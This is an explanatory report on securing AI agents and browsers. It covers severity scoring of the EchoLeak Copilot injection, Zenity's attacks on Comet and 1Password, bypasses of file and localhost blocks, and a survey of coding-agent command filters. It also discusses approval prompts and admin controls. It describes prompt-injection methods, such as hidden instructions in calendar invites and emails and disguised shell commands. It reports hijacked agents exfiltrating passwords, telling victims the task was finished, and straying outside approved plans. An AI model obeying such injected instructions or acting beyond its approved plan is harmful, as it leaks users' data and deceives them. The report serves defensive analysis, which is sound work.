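The numbers in brackets are FIRST's fixed weights. Scope has no weight of its own but determines which formula applies. Using Microsoft's answers, the first step combines the three kinds of loss:

1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) = 0.6568

The formula for a changed scope turns this into an impact value:

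7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 4.717

The first four answers in the table give a value for exploitability, or how easily an attacker can use the flaw:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

When the scope is changed, the base score is 1.08 times the sum of impact and exploitability, up to a maximum of 10. For EchoLeak, that is 1.08 × 8.604 = 9.29. CVSS always rounds up to one decimal place, so the score is 9.3, which is rated critical.

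With NIST's answers, the impact is only 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595. Adding the same exploitability gives 7.48, which is not multiplied by 1.08. The score rounds up to 7.5, so NIST rates the flaw as high.

Most of the gap comes from scope, which is hard to judge for an agent. Scope changes when a flaw in one component affects something under a different security authority, the mechanism that controls access. Copilot, the mailbox and the company's files all belong to Microsoft 365, which supports NIST's rating of unchanged scope. Microsoft's rating of changed scope fits Reddy and Gujral's description of an outsider's email crossing a trust boundary to reach internal data. Neither organisation explains its choice in the record.

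Disagreement on this scale is normal. In NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation as of 07/18/2025* (2025), the two organisations appear to agree on 263 of 320 answers (82%), or about 1.4 disagreements per flaw. The formula is also less exact than its decimals suggest. FIRST fitted the weights to experts' severity ratings of real flaws and accepted errors of up to half a point, so a combination that the experts meant to be high can score up to 9.3, the same as EchoLeak. Critics had found parts of the formula's design unintuitive and unjustified, so NIST (2022) examined whether it reflects expert opinion.

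### Whether asking for a summary is user interaction

Microsoft and NIST agree that EchoLeak needs no user interaction, but this is the most debatable answer in their scoring. Changing it to "required" would lower the value for user interaction from 0.85 to 0.62 and reduce the exploitability subscore to 2.835. Microsoft's score would drop from 9.3 (critical) to 8.2 (high), and NIST's from 7.5 (high) to 6.5 (medium).

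The case for "none" is that the victim does nothing unusual. Aim Labs (2025) described an attack that worked "without relying on specific user behavior", which security researchers call a zero-click attack. The victim doesn't have to open the stranger's email or click anything in it. An attacker can expect anyone who has Copilot to ask it something eventually.

But the attacker has to wait for that question. Reddy and Gujral assume that the victim uses Copilot at least occasionally. FIRST reserves "none" for flaws that can be exploited "solely at the will of the attacker", without the participation of a user or a process that a user started. Its example of required interaction is a flaw that an attacker can exploit only while an administrator installs a program. Like the Copilot user, that administrator is doing ordinary work and may know nothing of the attack. Under the wording of version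 3.1, "required" seems the better answer for EchoLeak, and 8.2 the better score.

Microsoft did rate user interaction as "required" for the flaw that Permiso reported, where the victim had to ask for a summary and then click a link. It also rated the scope as "unchanged", and the score was 7.1. Microsoft may count a click on the attacker's link as user interaction, but not a request to the assistant.

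The newer CVSS 4.0 handles such cases better. CERT/CC's *User Interaction* explains that it divides interaction into passive, where the user does something limited and involuntary, and active, where the user consciously engages with the attacker's material or subverts a protection. Asking for a summary of one's mail would probably count as passive, and clicking the link in a fake alert as active. If Dana's assistant summarised new mail every morning on its own, "none" would be correct in either version. The report should therefore state what prompts the agent to read the hostile text.

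### What the score leaves out for agents

CVSS 3.1 has no metric for an attack's success rate. The closest is attack complexity, which is low if the attacker "can expect repeatable success" and high if success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control. Changing it from low to high would reduce EchoLeak's score from 9.3 to 7.5. An attack that works one time in ten could reasonably get either rating, since each attempt is unreliable but a stranger can easily send thirty emails. The researcher should give the measured success rate next to the score and explain the choice of rating.

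The base score also does not reflect what a particular deployer allows, because it is based on a reasonable worst case across all customers. CVSS has an optional environmental score for local conditions, but a company has to calculate it itself, as vendors typically publish only the base score. A company that had kept Copilot away from everything sensitive could rate the loss of confidentiality as low instead of high, and its own score for EchoLeak would be 7.2.

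CVSS also doesn't account for the number of connected tools. A vulnerability that exposes an assistant's entire mailbox already gets the highest rating for confidentiality impact, so giving the assistant access to the company's files and customer database doesn't raise that part of the score.

Another optional part of CVSS lowers the score once the vendor has fixed the flaw. Microsoft recorded that EchoLeak had an official fix and no available attack code, which together lower its score from 9.3 to 8.1. FIRST defines an official fix as a complete solution from the vendor. CVSS has a separate value for temporary fixes, but none for a permanent change that stops only the reported attack.

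### Severity scales for AI systems

On Microsoft's severity scale for AI flaws, a prompt injection that steals another user's data, or takes privileged actions in that user's name, is critical if it needs no user interaction. If it needs one or more clicks, it is "important", the next level down. Microsoft uses the scale as a guideline and also considers how easy the attack is, but the scale has no separate entries for the success rate or the agent's tools.

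Microsoft's severity ratings can differ from its CVSS scores. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26164* (2026) lists a Copilot flaw that Microsoft rates as critical but scores at 7.5, with the same eight CVSS answers NIST gave for EchoLeak. The mismatch is wider in STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-24299* (2026), which lists another critical Copilot flaw that scores only 5.3. Its CVSS answers include high complexity and required user interaction, which would both normally count against a critical rating. A company that sorts its queue by CVSS score would put this flaw well below others that Microsoft considers less serious.

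The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses a method called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, which doesn't produce an overall score. It records whether anyone has exploited a flaw, whether attackers could automate the attack and how much control they would gain. For EchoLeak, CISA recorded no exploitation, an attack that could be automated and total technical impact. For Permiso's flaw, it also recorded no exploitation, but judged that attackers could not automate the attack and that the technical impact was partial.

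OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, is working on a version of this method for agents. It also has a numerical system, the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Version 0.8 came out in March 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. An assessor gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors, such as how freely it acts without human approval, how powerful its tools are and whether it keeps memories between sessions. The total determines how far the score moves from the CVSS score towards 10:

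AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × total / 10 × threat) × mitigation

The threat value is 1 if attackers already use the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. The mitigation value ranges from 1 for weak or absent protections to 0.67 for strong ones. OWASP describes the 0.67 minimum as provisional. The formula requires a CVSS 4.0 score, so EchoLeak's 9.3 can't be used in it.

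In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually steers an assistant into giving inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is only 2.1, but the ten factors add up to 6.5. This adds 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98 to the CVSS score, for a total of 7.1, which is rated high.

AIVSS accounts for an agent's tools and permissions, but it may not help much with sorting a long queue of reports. Of OWASP's ten examples, three are critical under CVSS alone and seven under AIVSS, and none scores below 7.1. OWASP also advises treating all scores in the same severity band as equal. AIVSS still omits the attack's success rate, and one of its ten factors gives an agent a higher score for behaving unpredictably. An agent that obeys the stranger's email every time could therefore score lower than one that obeys it only occasionally.

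OWASP's advice on using a score is more useful. When most of the score comes from the agent's factors, OWASP recommends limiting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory instead of focusing on the technical flaw. For Dana's assistant, that could mean letting it search less of the mailbox or having it ask her before it sends anything.

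## Blocking a capability in code: file access in the Comet browser

In early 2026 Perplexity, an AI search company, changed the code of its Comet browser to stop the built-in assistant from opening any files on the user's computer. The assistant reads pages, clicks buttons and fills in forms for the user. Perplexity made the change in response to a vulnerability report from Zenity Labs, the research arm of Bargury's company Zenity, which showed that a stranger could use a calendar invitation to make the assistant read local files and send their contents out.

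This kind of fix is a hard boundary, a limit that ordinary code enforces regardless of the model's output. A soft guardrail, such as a trained refusal or a detector that looks for injected text, depends on a model's output. Comet's file block is a useful example of a hard boundary because Zenity Labs published a dated history of it and the researchers got past it twice.

### From a calendar invitation to local files

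Any ordinary browser can display files on the user's computer. If the user types an address beginning with file://, the browser shows a list of folders. This is fairly safe because, as CyberScoop's *Researchers discover suite of agentic AI browser vulnerabilities* explains, a traditional browser opens local files only when the user explicitly tells it to.

Comet had the same ability, and its assistant could use it too, opening the file system when the researchers asked. Jungco (2026) reports in *Perplexity AI Browser Flaw Could Let Calendar Invites Access Local Files* that Bargury told *The Register* that Perplexity had not restricted what the agent could reach there. The only safeguard was the model's judgement about whether the user wanted a file opened.

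Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes how an attacker could exploit this. The researchers set up two Google accounts, one for the attacker and one for the victim, and put a file of invented passwords on the victim's computer. The attacker's account sent an invitation to what looked like a job interview, with instructions for the assistant further down, where few people would scroll. When the victim asked Comet to accept the meeting, the assistant read the whole invitation and followed the instructions to the researchers' website. Further instructions there led it to the local folders, where it opened the password file and sent its contents out in a request for an outside web page. In one version of the attack, Comet warned the user after the data had gone, while in another, which ran in the background, it gave no warning.

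Zenity Labs calls this a zero-click attack, although the victim has to ask Comet to accept the meeting. It calls the underlying problem "intent collision", meaning that the agent merges the user's request and the attacker's instructions into one plan.

Perplexity could have tried to block any of the attack's three parts. The injected text was the hardest to remove, because the same instructions could have arrived in an email, a document or a web page. The attack exfiltrated data through ordinary page loading, which a browser can't do without. File access was much easier to give up, because people use an AI browser mainly for tasks on the web and could still open their own files by hand after the fix.

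### 132 days from report to publication

Zenity Labs gives these dates for the disclosure:

| Day | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 October 2025 | Zenity Labs reports the flaw to Perplexity |
| 30 | 21 November 2025 | Bugcrowd, a bug bounty platform, raises the report's severity to P1, its highest level |
| 43 | 4 December 2025 | Perplexity acknowledges the flaw and says it is working on a fix |
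| 56 | 17 December 2025 | The two companies discuss possible fixes and set up a direct channel |
| 93 | 23 January 2026 | Perplexity releases a first patch |
| 97 | 27 January 2026 | Zenity Labs confirms that the original attack fails, reports a bypass and extends the disclosure window from 90 to 120 days |
| 112 | 11 February 2026 | Perplexity releases a second patch |
| 114 | 13 February 2026 | Zenity Labs confirms that the second patch works |
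| 132 | 3 March 2026 | Zenity Labs publishes |

The ninety-day window ran out on 20 January, three days before the first patch and a week before Zenity Labs extended it. If the researchers had published then, the attack would still have worked against Comet's users. Attackers could have bypassed the first patch with a small change to the attack, so publishing as soon as it came out, without testing it, would also have put users at risk.

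Much of the time passed before the two companies were in close contact. Perplexity acknowledged the flaw on day 43, and the companies met to discuss possible fixes almost two weeks later. Once Zenity Labs could report the bypass directly, Perplexity took 15 days to issue the second patch.

These dates come from Zenity, which sells protection for AI agents, and its accounts differ on when Perplexity released the second patch. In a separate article about hard boundaries, Zenity says that Perplexity released it on the day it learned of the bypass. According to Zenity's dated timeline, which seems more reliable, Perplexity started work that day and released the patch on 11 February. Zenity has little reason to flatter Perplexity, though, and it praised the company for taking the report seriously, rating the flaw as critical and choosing a fix in code.

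### Why a rule in code is stronger than a refusal

An attacker can practice against a soft guardrail. The researchers tried their invitation on their own accounts, saw where Comet's protections stopped it, changed the wording and tried again. They had no limit on attempts, so they could continue until the attack worked reliably with many different user requests. A real attacker could do the same in private and then send the victim a single invitation. Even a guardrail that stops 99 injections out of 100 is weak against someone who can try hundreds of times and learn from each refusal. Zenity Labs points out, though, that these repeated attempts are noisy, which gives the vendor a chance to notice them.

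An attacker can't get past a hard boundary by rewording the injected text. Even if the text makes the model try to open a file as a step in accepting the meeting, the browser blocks the attempt. Zenity's article credits the distinction between soft guardrails and hard boundaries to the security writer Idan Habler, and cites similar advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to concentrate on deterministic safeguards, which always respond the same way to the same input.

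This consistency also makes a hard boundary easier to test. If a version of the browser blocks an address once, it will block it again, so a vendor can test a list of dangerous addresses before every release. Ten refusals from a model are much weaker evidence, because an attack that works only occasionally can easily fail ten times in a row.

Perplexity also made the assistant stricter about asking the user before taking sensitive actions. Zenity Labs welcomes this change but considers it a soft safeguard, and says the file block is what stops the attack.

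A weakness of a hard boundary is that any mistake in it is also consistent. If an attacker finds a form of address that the rule misses, that address will get past the block every time, on every copy of the browser, until the vendor releases another patch. The attacker still has to get the model to follow the injected text, but such injections had worked all along.

### How the researchers got past the block

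In March, Zenity Labs wrote that the agent could not open addresses that begin with file:// "no matter the prompt or the situation". By then the researchers had bypassed the first version of the block, and they later bypassed the second. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, a summary of its attacks on several AI browsers, describes both bypasses. Each used an address written slightly differently from the blocked form but leading to the same file.

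A browser accepts many spellings of a web address and interprets each one to find what it points to. A filter that only compares the text of the address with a pattern can let through an address that the browser then treats as a local file. Perplexity hasn't published its filter, but both bypasses fit this explanation.

Perplexity fixed the first bypass with its patch of 11 February, but there is no public sign that it has fixed the second. As of 26 November 2026, Zenity's page says only that Zenity disclosed the additional bypasses to Perplexity. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* reported in August that Zenity had bypassed the block twice, and it doesn't mention a fix either. Perplexity can update the browser at any time, so it may have fixed the second bypass without announcing it. Until somebody confirms a fix, Comet's users can't rely on the block to keep the agent out of their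 files.

Zenity concludes from the bypasses that even hard boundaries are difficult to maintain, and that an agent which follows untrusted instructions can almost always find another way to the same result. This differs sharply from its article earlier in the year, which called hard boundaries the only reliable way to prevent such attacks. Calcalist's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports that Zenity announced $125 million in new funding in the same week in August that it presented the attacks at Black Hat, a security conference.

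Two bypasses of one filter aren't enough to establish such a general claim. A browser has a limited number of ways to open a local file, which its developers can identify, and a rule at the point where the browser reads from the disk would cover them all. The bypasses are better evidence that Perplexity put the check in the wrong place, or wrote it the wrong way round. The abstract of Bargury's talk *PleaseFix* (2026) is also more favourable to hard boundaries than Zenity's summary. It says that some browsers made the researchers' work meaningfully harder with measures that included deterministic filters, although the team found ways past them.

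### Blocking the bad or allowing only the good

Comet's file block seems to have worked as a denylist, which blocks only the addresses listed in it, since addresses that its developers hadn't thought of got through. An allowlist would have refused every address that wasn't explicitly permitted.

If the rule had instead let the agent open only ordinary web addresses, those beginning with https://, both bypasses would have failed even if nobody at Perplexity had known about them. An allowlist still contains mistakes, but they are usually less harmful. The agent refuses to open something harmless, a user complains and the vendor adds it to the list. With a denylist, the vendor learns of a gap when a researcher reports it or an attacker uses it.

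The browser also has to check every page it is about to load for the agent against the allowlist, however the agent got there, and it has to do this after working out what the address means. In Zenity's attack, the assistant reached the local folders through a button on the researchers' website instead of writing out their address, so a check on the addresses that the model writes would have missed it.

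The operating system can enforce the limit at a deeper level. If the agent runs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with no permission to read the user's documents, it can't open those files however their addresses are spelled. In principle, this is a stronger approach than another correction to an address filter. Perplexity made its sandbox for AI agents open source in October 2026, according to *Perplexity to give away its AI security software* (Albergotti, 2026). The company says the tool can keep agents contained.

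Allowlists help less when the permitted category is itself dangerous. A rule that lets an agent open any web address protects local files, but it also lets the agent open the attacker's website and the user's mailbox. A narrower list would name only the sites the agent needs for its current task. Google's Chrome browser takes this approach with Origin Sets, one of the deterministic and model-based defences that Parker (2025), of the Chrome security team, announced for its agent. A person or a program has to decide which sites to list for each task, and if the list leaves out a site the agent needs, the agent can't finish the task.

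### The same mistake in coding agents

Many coding agents have a filter that is supposed to stop them from running dangerous commands, such as one that deletes a user's files. Adversa AI's *GuardFall*, published in June 2026, tested the protections of 11 popular open-source agents and found that 10 could run harmful commands that an attacker had planted. Adversa AI, like Zenity, sells security for AI systems. The press-friendly version of this result is that the filters failed in 10 of 11 agents, but half of those 10 had no such filter to defeat:

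| Protection | Agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that matches the raw text of a command | Hermes, opencode, Goose | Hermes's filter failed against all five types of disguise; 16 of 16 test commands got past opencode's and 22 of 23 past Goose's |
| Filter that first splits the command into its parts | Cline (optional setting), Roo Code | 2 of 13 got past Cline's filter and 4 of 18 past Roo Code's |
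| No filter; the user approves commands | Aider, Plandex, Open Interpreter | No protection once the user or a project's settings turn approval off |
| Container, a disposable environment | OpenHands, SWE-agent | Protects the computer until the user switches to a mode without the container |
| Filter that interprets the command and asks when unsure | Continue | None of 21 ran without permission |

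The filters that match raw text fail for much the same reason as Comet's file block. Before running a command, the shell, the program that carries out typed commands, removes some characters and replaces others with stored values. An attacker can therefore write a command that doesn't match any forbidden pattern but becomes a forbidden command once the shell has changed it. These disguises are decades old. A longer list of patterns doesn't help, since Adversa AI found that a filter with thirty patterns failed at the same rate as one with three.

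The survey also includes a small direct comparison of denylists and allowlists. Adversa AI ran the same 13 commands against Cline's optional filter in two configurations. Eight commands got through when the filter had only a list of forbidden commands, and two got through when it also had a list of permitted commands.

Cline and Roo Code show the limit of a coarse allowlist. A developer may allow a program that finds files because it seems harmless, but with a certain option the same program can delete the files it finds. Adversa AI used a permitted program in this way in its live attacks on both. A safe list would have to specify which options are allowed for each program, which is tedious to write and easy to get wrong.

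Continue's filter does better because it asks the user whenever it can't interpret something. It splits the command as the shell would, checks whether the shell would fill in any values later, and examines commands nested inside other commands. It also looks for output that goes straight into a program that would run it. It then compares the result with a list of forbidden actions. In a live test in its default mode, Continue blocked or asked about all 24 planted commands.

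This design makes Continue ask the user about many harmless commands. Continue also has a mode that answers these questions automatically, without a person reviewing the commands, and in that mode 18 of the 24 commands ran or would have run. The filter blocked the other six in both modes because they were on the list of commands Continue never permits.

According to Adversa AI, these attacks work only if approval or the container is off and the model follows the injected text. Many users turn these protections off for unattended automated jobs, and a malicious project can also switch approval off through its own settings file. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model used in all the live tests, reliably refused a plain instruction to run a destructive command, but it issued the same command when the instruction looked like a routine part of a software project. The survey covered only open-source agents,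 though Adversa AI expects closed products to fail in similar ways.

### Blocks on local services

A browser can also reach programs running on the user's own computer, at an address called localhost. Software developers use this address for tools such as database consoles and notebooks that run code. These tools often trust any request from the same machine, on the assumption that the user sent it.

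Google's Gemini in Chrome and Microsoft's Edge both try to stop their agents from opening localhost pages. Zenity says it quickly bypassed both blocks. It used Gemini to take control of a computer through a code notebook, and Edge to corrupt a database through its management program. Comet had no such block, and Zenity took full control of a computer by sending the agent to AI tools that the user had installed there.

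The Comet result also matters for the file block, because an attacker who controls the whole computer can read its files without using the browser. The block on file:// addresses could therefore work as Perplexity intended and still leave the files exposed, at least for people who run local tools like these.

Most users don't need agents to access localhost, so a vendor could reasonably turn that access off by default. Some developers would want it back so that an agent could help them test a website they are building on their own machine. Bargury describes localhost and file access in these browsers as design choices, not vulnerabilities.

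### What a perfect file block would leave exposed

Suppose Dana uses Comet, Perplexity has closed every gap in the file block, and she has no local services running. The agent then can't open the salary spreadsheet on her desktop or the text file where she keeps passwords, no matter how persuasive the injected text is or whether it arrives in an invitation, an email or a web page. This is very good protection for data that exists only on her computer's disk.

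Much of what Dana cares about is also online. If her documents folder syncs to a cloud drive, the agent can open the same spreadsheet there at an ordinary web address. It can also use any website where she is signed in, including her mail and her bank. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), from the security consultancy Trail of Bits, treats each of these sites as a separate trust zone with its own private data. A file block protects none of these zones. It doesn't even cover everything the browser stores. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) notes that Comet's assistant can read the user's browsing history.

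An attacker can do a lot without access to local files, as Zenity's other attacks show. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* describes one in which the user asks Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, to summarise recent emails. Hidden instructions in one email make the agent copy the inbox to the attacker and share everything in the user's Google Drive. In another attack, a comment on a social media post makes OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, send phishing messages to all the user's WhatsApp contacts. Attackers could also use Comet to reach accounts whose passwords were stored in 1Password, a password manager, if it was unlocked.

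A University of Washington team with no agent-security product to sell, and some funding from Microsoft, found a related weakness in AI browsers. The team examined how seven of them handle the same-origin policy, a rule dating from 1995 that stops one website from reading another's data, even when both are open in the same browser. An agent can undermine the policy by reading a page on one site and typing what it finds into another. The team found conditions for this kind of attack in four of the seven browsers, including Comet, and carried one out against Atlas. In that attack, a malicious site embedded in another page got the agent to hand over information from the surrounding page.

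The browsers that gave their agents fewer permissions were generally safer. Firefox's AI Mode, which could do the least, was the least risky. Perplexity removed the Comet agent's access to local files without losing much that customers wanted. It can't do the same with signed-in websites, because an agent that couldn't use them would be unable to accept Dana's meeting invitations.

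## Confirmations, blocked sites and administrator controls

Perplexity let customers choose which signed-in websites Comet's agent may enter and made the agent ask for approval before more of its actions there. Other vendors offer similar settings, many of which are off by default. Approval prompts only help if people read them.

### An unlocked password vault

Zenity Labs also used Comet to attack the password manager 1Password. In September 2025, 1Password and Comet's maker, Perplexity, had announced a partnership that brought 1Password's browser extension into Comet. The researchers wanted to know what a hijacked agent could do with the extension.

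1Password designed its defences mainly against outsiders. To sign in on a new device, a user needs both a password and a Secret Key, a code that the company can't recover. But on a device already in use, 1Password's browser extension could stay unlocked for up to eight hours by default, and it signed the user in to 1Password's website automatically. Comet's agent worked in the same browser, so it could get into the user's account through that automatic sign-in.

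As in the attack on local files, the victim asked Comet to handle a calendar invitation that contained hidden instructions. The agent went to the vault's website, opened an entry, revealed the password and sent it to the researchers in an ordinary page request. In a more ambitious version, it changed the password of the 1Password account itself and sent out everything an attacker would need to sign in elsewhere, including the Secret Key. Comet then told the victim the task was finished.

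Zenity Labs reported this to both companies on 3 November 2025. Three weeks later 1Password concluded that the behaviour was not a vulnerability in its product or security model. It still added protections, and on 30 January 2026 it published Hall and Sen's *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension*. The advisory is for people who leave the extension unlocked while an AI browser or assistant reads untrusted content. It recommends that they turn off automatic sign-in to 1Password's website, lock the extension when they browse untrusted content, and consider having the extension ask before it fills in a login.

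Hall and Sen call the problem an "ecosystem-level risk" and stress that nothing bypassed 1Password's security controls. The extension fills in passwords only on matching websites, for example, and can't export a whole vault at once. These limits are real but mostly irrelevant here, because the agent didn't need to fill a password into a fake site or export anything. It could read many entries, one at a time, on 1Password's own website, where, as the advisory acknowledges, an agent can view and edit whatever the user can.

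By 13 February Perplexity had made three changes of its own. Together, the two companies' protections look like this:

| Protection | On by default? | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Comet detects this kind of injected text better | Yes | Makes the attack less likely to work |
| Comet asks for approval before more sensitive actions | Yes | Stops the attack if the user refuses |
| Comet's agent can't operate on sites the user lists | No | Stops the attack if 1Password's site is on the list |
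| 1Password doesn't sign in to its website automatically | No | Stops the attack in combination with the next setting |
| 1Password asks before it fills in a login | No | Stops the agent from signing in by autofill without the user's consent |

The two default protections are soft guardrails or depend on the user's attention. Zenity Labs considers the site block the strongest of Perplexity's changes because it applies regardless of the injected text, but users had to find the setting and enter each sensitive site by hand. The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser* also contrasts this with the block on local files, which protected every user without configuration.

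1Password had a reasonable case for leaving automatic sign-in on. Turning it off would have inconvenienced customers who don't use an AI browser, who are presumably the majority. Perplexity's choice is harder to defend, since everyone who uses Comet has an agent in the browser. It could have blocked the agent from the main password managers' sites by default. The extension can fill in logins on other sites, so few tasks require an agent to browse the vault, and anyone who needed that could have removed the block.

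### What two-factor authentication would have changed

Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from the user's phone. Zenity Labs says this would have prevented the full account takeover. The agent could still have changed the password, but the attacker would have needed the second proof to sign in from another computer. The user might still have been locked out, because only the attacker would have known the new password.

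Single sign-on, in which employees sign in through their company's own system, would have stopped the attack a step earlier. With it, users can't reset their 1Password password without an administrator's approval, so an agent acting as the user can't reset it either.

Neither measure would have stopped the agent from reading passwords out of the vault, because the user had already signed in and the agent was working inside that session. If an account has its own second factor, a stolen password may not be enough to get into it. But some people store their recovery codes in the same vault, and the agent could read those too.

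Newer products try to keep passwords away from the agent. With 1Password for Claude, the user approves each request in the 1Password desktop app, which then fills the login directly into the page. 1Password says that the password never enters the model's context. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a separate secure form for signing in to websites. These designs would have made it much harder to steal a password as it was being used. They don't limit what the agent does once it is signed in, so an attacker could still use a signed-in agent to read Dana's mail without her password.

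### Lists of permitted and forbidden sites

Companies can usually set stricter limits than individual customers can. Perplexity's business customers can give the agent one of three levels of access to a site, according to Morales in *Managing Comet Assistant permissions*. Browser Control lets it read and act, Read Only lets it read but not click or type, and No Access prevents both.

These settings override the general switch for the assistant, which an administrator might not expect. Suppose Dana's employer has given the agent Browser Control over its mail site and then turns the assistant off during an incident. The agent can still act on the mail site until someone changes that setting too. The override also lets the company build an allowlist by turning the assistant off in general and permitting it on a few sites.

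Only Team and Enterprise administrators can list the sites that Claude in Chrome may use and the sites it may never use. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome admin controls* recommends starting with a restrictive allowlist and expanding it over time. Individual subscribers rely on Anthropic's own blocklist, which covers categories such as adult and piracy sites, and on a rule that Claude asks before it opens a financial site.

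The extension is on by default for Team customers, and for Enterprise customers that haven't already disabled it, so a company that does nothing has the agent without its own list of allowed or blocked sites. For organisations that have enabled Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, the extension is off by default. Even after an owner turns it on, Claude can't open any site until the owner permits some or changes the default policy. Anthropic could offer every company these defaults, though many would probably find them irritating.

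Google has policies that allow or block particular sites for auto browse, the feature that lets Gemini carry out tasks in Chrome. Its documentation is inconsistent about who can use them. Google's page for administrators, *Gemini in Chrome*, lists auto browse as unavailable to users with company-managed accounts, but Google Cloud says companies can now turn it on by policy for eligible Workspace users. Gemini can also sign in to sites through Google Password Manager if the user agrees, so a company that wants to keep an agent away from passwords has to consider that permission as well as the site list.

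OpenAI scheduled its Atlas browser to stop working on 9 August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, and directed users to ChatGPT's desktop app and Chrome extension. OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* describes how companies can set separate rules for uploads, downloads and advanced access to the browser's internals, so a company could let an agent read a supplier's portal but not upload files to it.

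All these lists take work to maintain. Someone has to remember to update a blocklist when the firm changes its payroll provider, and staff have to request each new site they need added to an allowlist.

Even with a well-kept list, a hijacked agent can do harm on the permitted sites. If Dana's agent may use her mail site, a stranger's email can make it forward bank details from her mailbox. Setting the mail site to Read Only would prevent the forwarding, but an agent that can read the mailbox and has Browser Control over another site can copy what it reads into a form on that site. An administrator who checks permissions one site at a time may miss this, because each permission looks reasonable on its own.

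Vendors leave much of the responsibility for safe use to their customers, as Anthropic's advice shows. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* promotes the extension for internal dashboards and vendor portals, using the customer's existing logins. *Use Claude in Chrome safely* strongly advises against accessing work accounts with sensitive company data, so a firm can follow both pages only if its dashboards contain no such data. Under the same guidance, the customer remains responsible for everything Claude does in the browser.

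### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

A restricted mode switches off a group of risky features at once, so nobody has to list sites. OpenAI launched its version, Lockdown Mode, for business, education and healthcare customers in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes it as unnecessary for most users and intended for a small group of people, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations.

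In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT browses only cached copies of web pages, so it can't send data to an attacker by requesting a page. The mode also disables agent mode and deep research, which carries out long web searches, and stops ChatGPT from downloading files. These hard limits would have blocked the page request that carried passwords out of Comet, but they also remove most of ChatGPT's ability to act as an agent on the web.

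The mode has some gaps, according to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*. It doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. People with personal accounts can turn it off for a single chat, and they may be most tempted to do so when a task needs the live web. In company-managed workspaces, the mode doesn't automatically disable connected apps, so the administrator has to choose which apps and actions to leave on. OpenAI advises against enabling actions that write or send anything unless the company is sure no attacker could see the result.

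Lockdown Mode also leaves the injected text in place. Instructions hidden in an uploaded file can still change ChatGPT's answer, even when they can't make it send anything out.

### Whether people read approval prompts

An approval prompt lets a person judge each case, which seems to make it the most flexible control. But it tends to fail because it takes a little of the user's time on every action.

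Anthropic published the best available figures for Claude Code in August 2026. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are presumably harmless, so that rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

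The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check, in which a separate classifier reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

Adding a tired reviewer to the automated check seems to help very little. The check missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Together they would have stopped 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone.

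Anthropic had a reason to welcome this result, since it was about to make the automated check the default. The testers also worked in a test environment and may be more careful with their own files. But Anthropic's usage data supports the result. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections are probably about how to do the work rather than safety, but they suggest that people do read questions that are infrequent and about something they care about.

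Confirmation prompts in a browser may be easier to judge than prompts to approve shell commands. Dana would probably notice a request to send mail to an address she doesn't know, at least if it were the only request that morning. Google seems to have designed auto browse with this in mind, as it pauses for consequential steps such as making a purchase or sending an email. But data can leak without such a step. The passwords left Comet in a page request, which looked like routine browsing and triggered no confirmation.

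The timing of an approval also matters. In Claude in Chrome's ask-first mode, now called "Manually approve", Claude proposes a plan that names the websites it will use. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, once the user accepts the plan, Claude asks again only for further sites or sensitive steps. The user therefore approves the plan before Claude has read the email that might hijack it. OpenAI's enterprise controls similarly allow an approval for a website to last for a whole conversation, including whatever the agent does after reading hostile content.

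A plan could still limit the damage if ordinary code enforced it. In an early test, though, Zenity Labs saw Claude open Wikipedia, which wasn't in the approved plan, with no attacker involved (Hackread's *Researchers Warn of Data Exposure Risks in Claude Chrome Extension*). Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes an attack that succeeded even in the ask-first mode. Anthropic closed the first report as informative and ruled a second, related one ineligible for its disclosure programme.

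An approval may not come from the user. In May 2026, researchers at Manifold reported that another browser extension could forge clicks in Claude's extension. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix". 1Password's confirmation for filling in a login is better protected because it appears in a pop-up the agent can't see.

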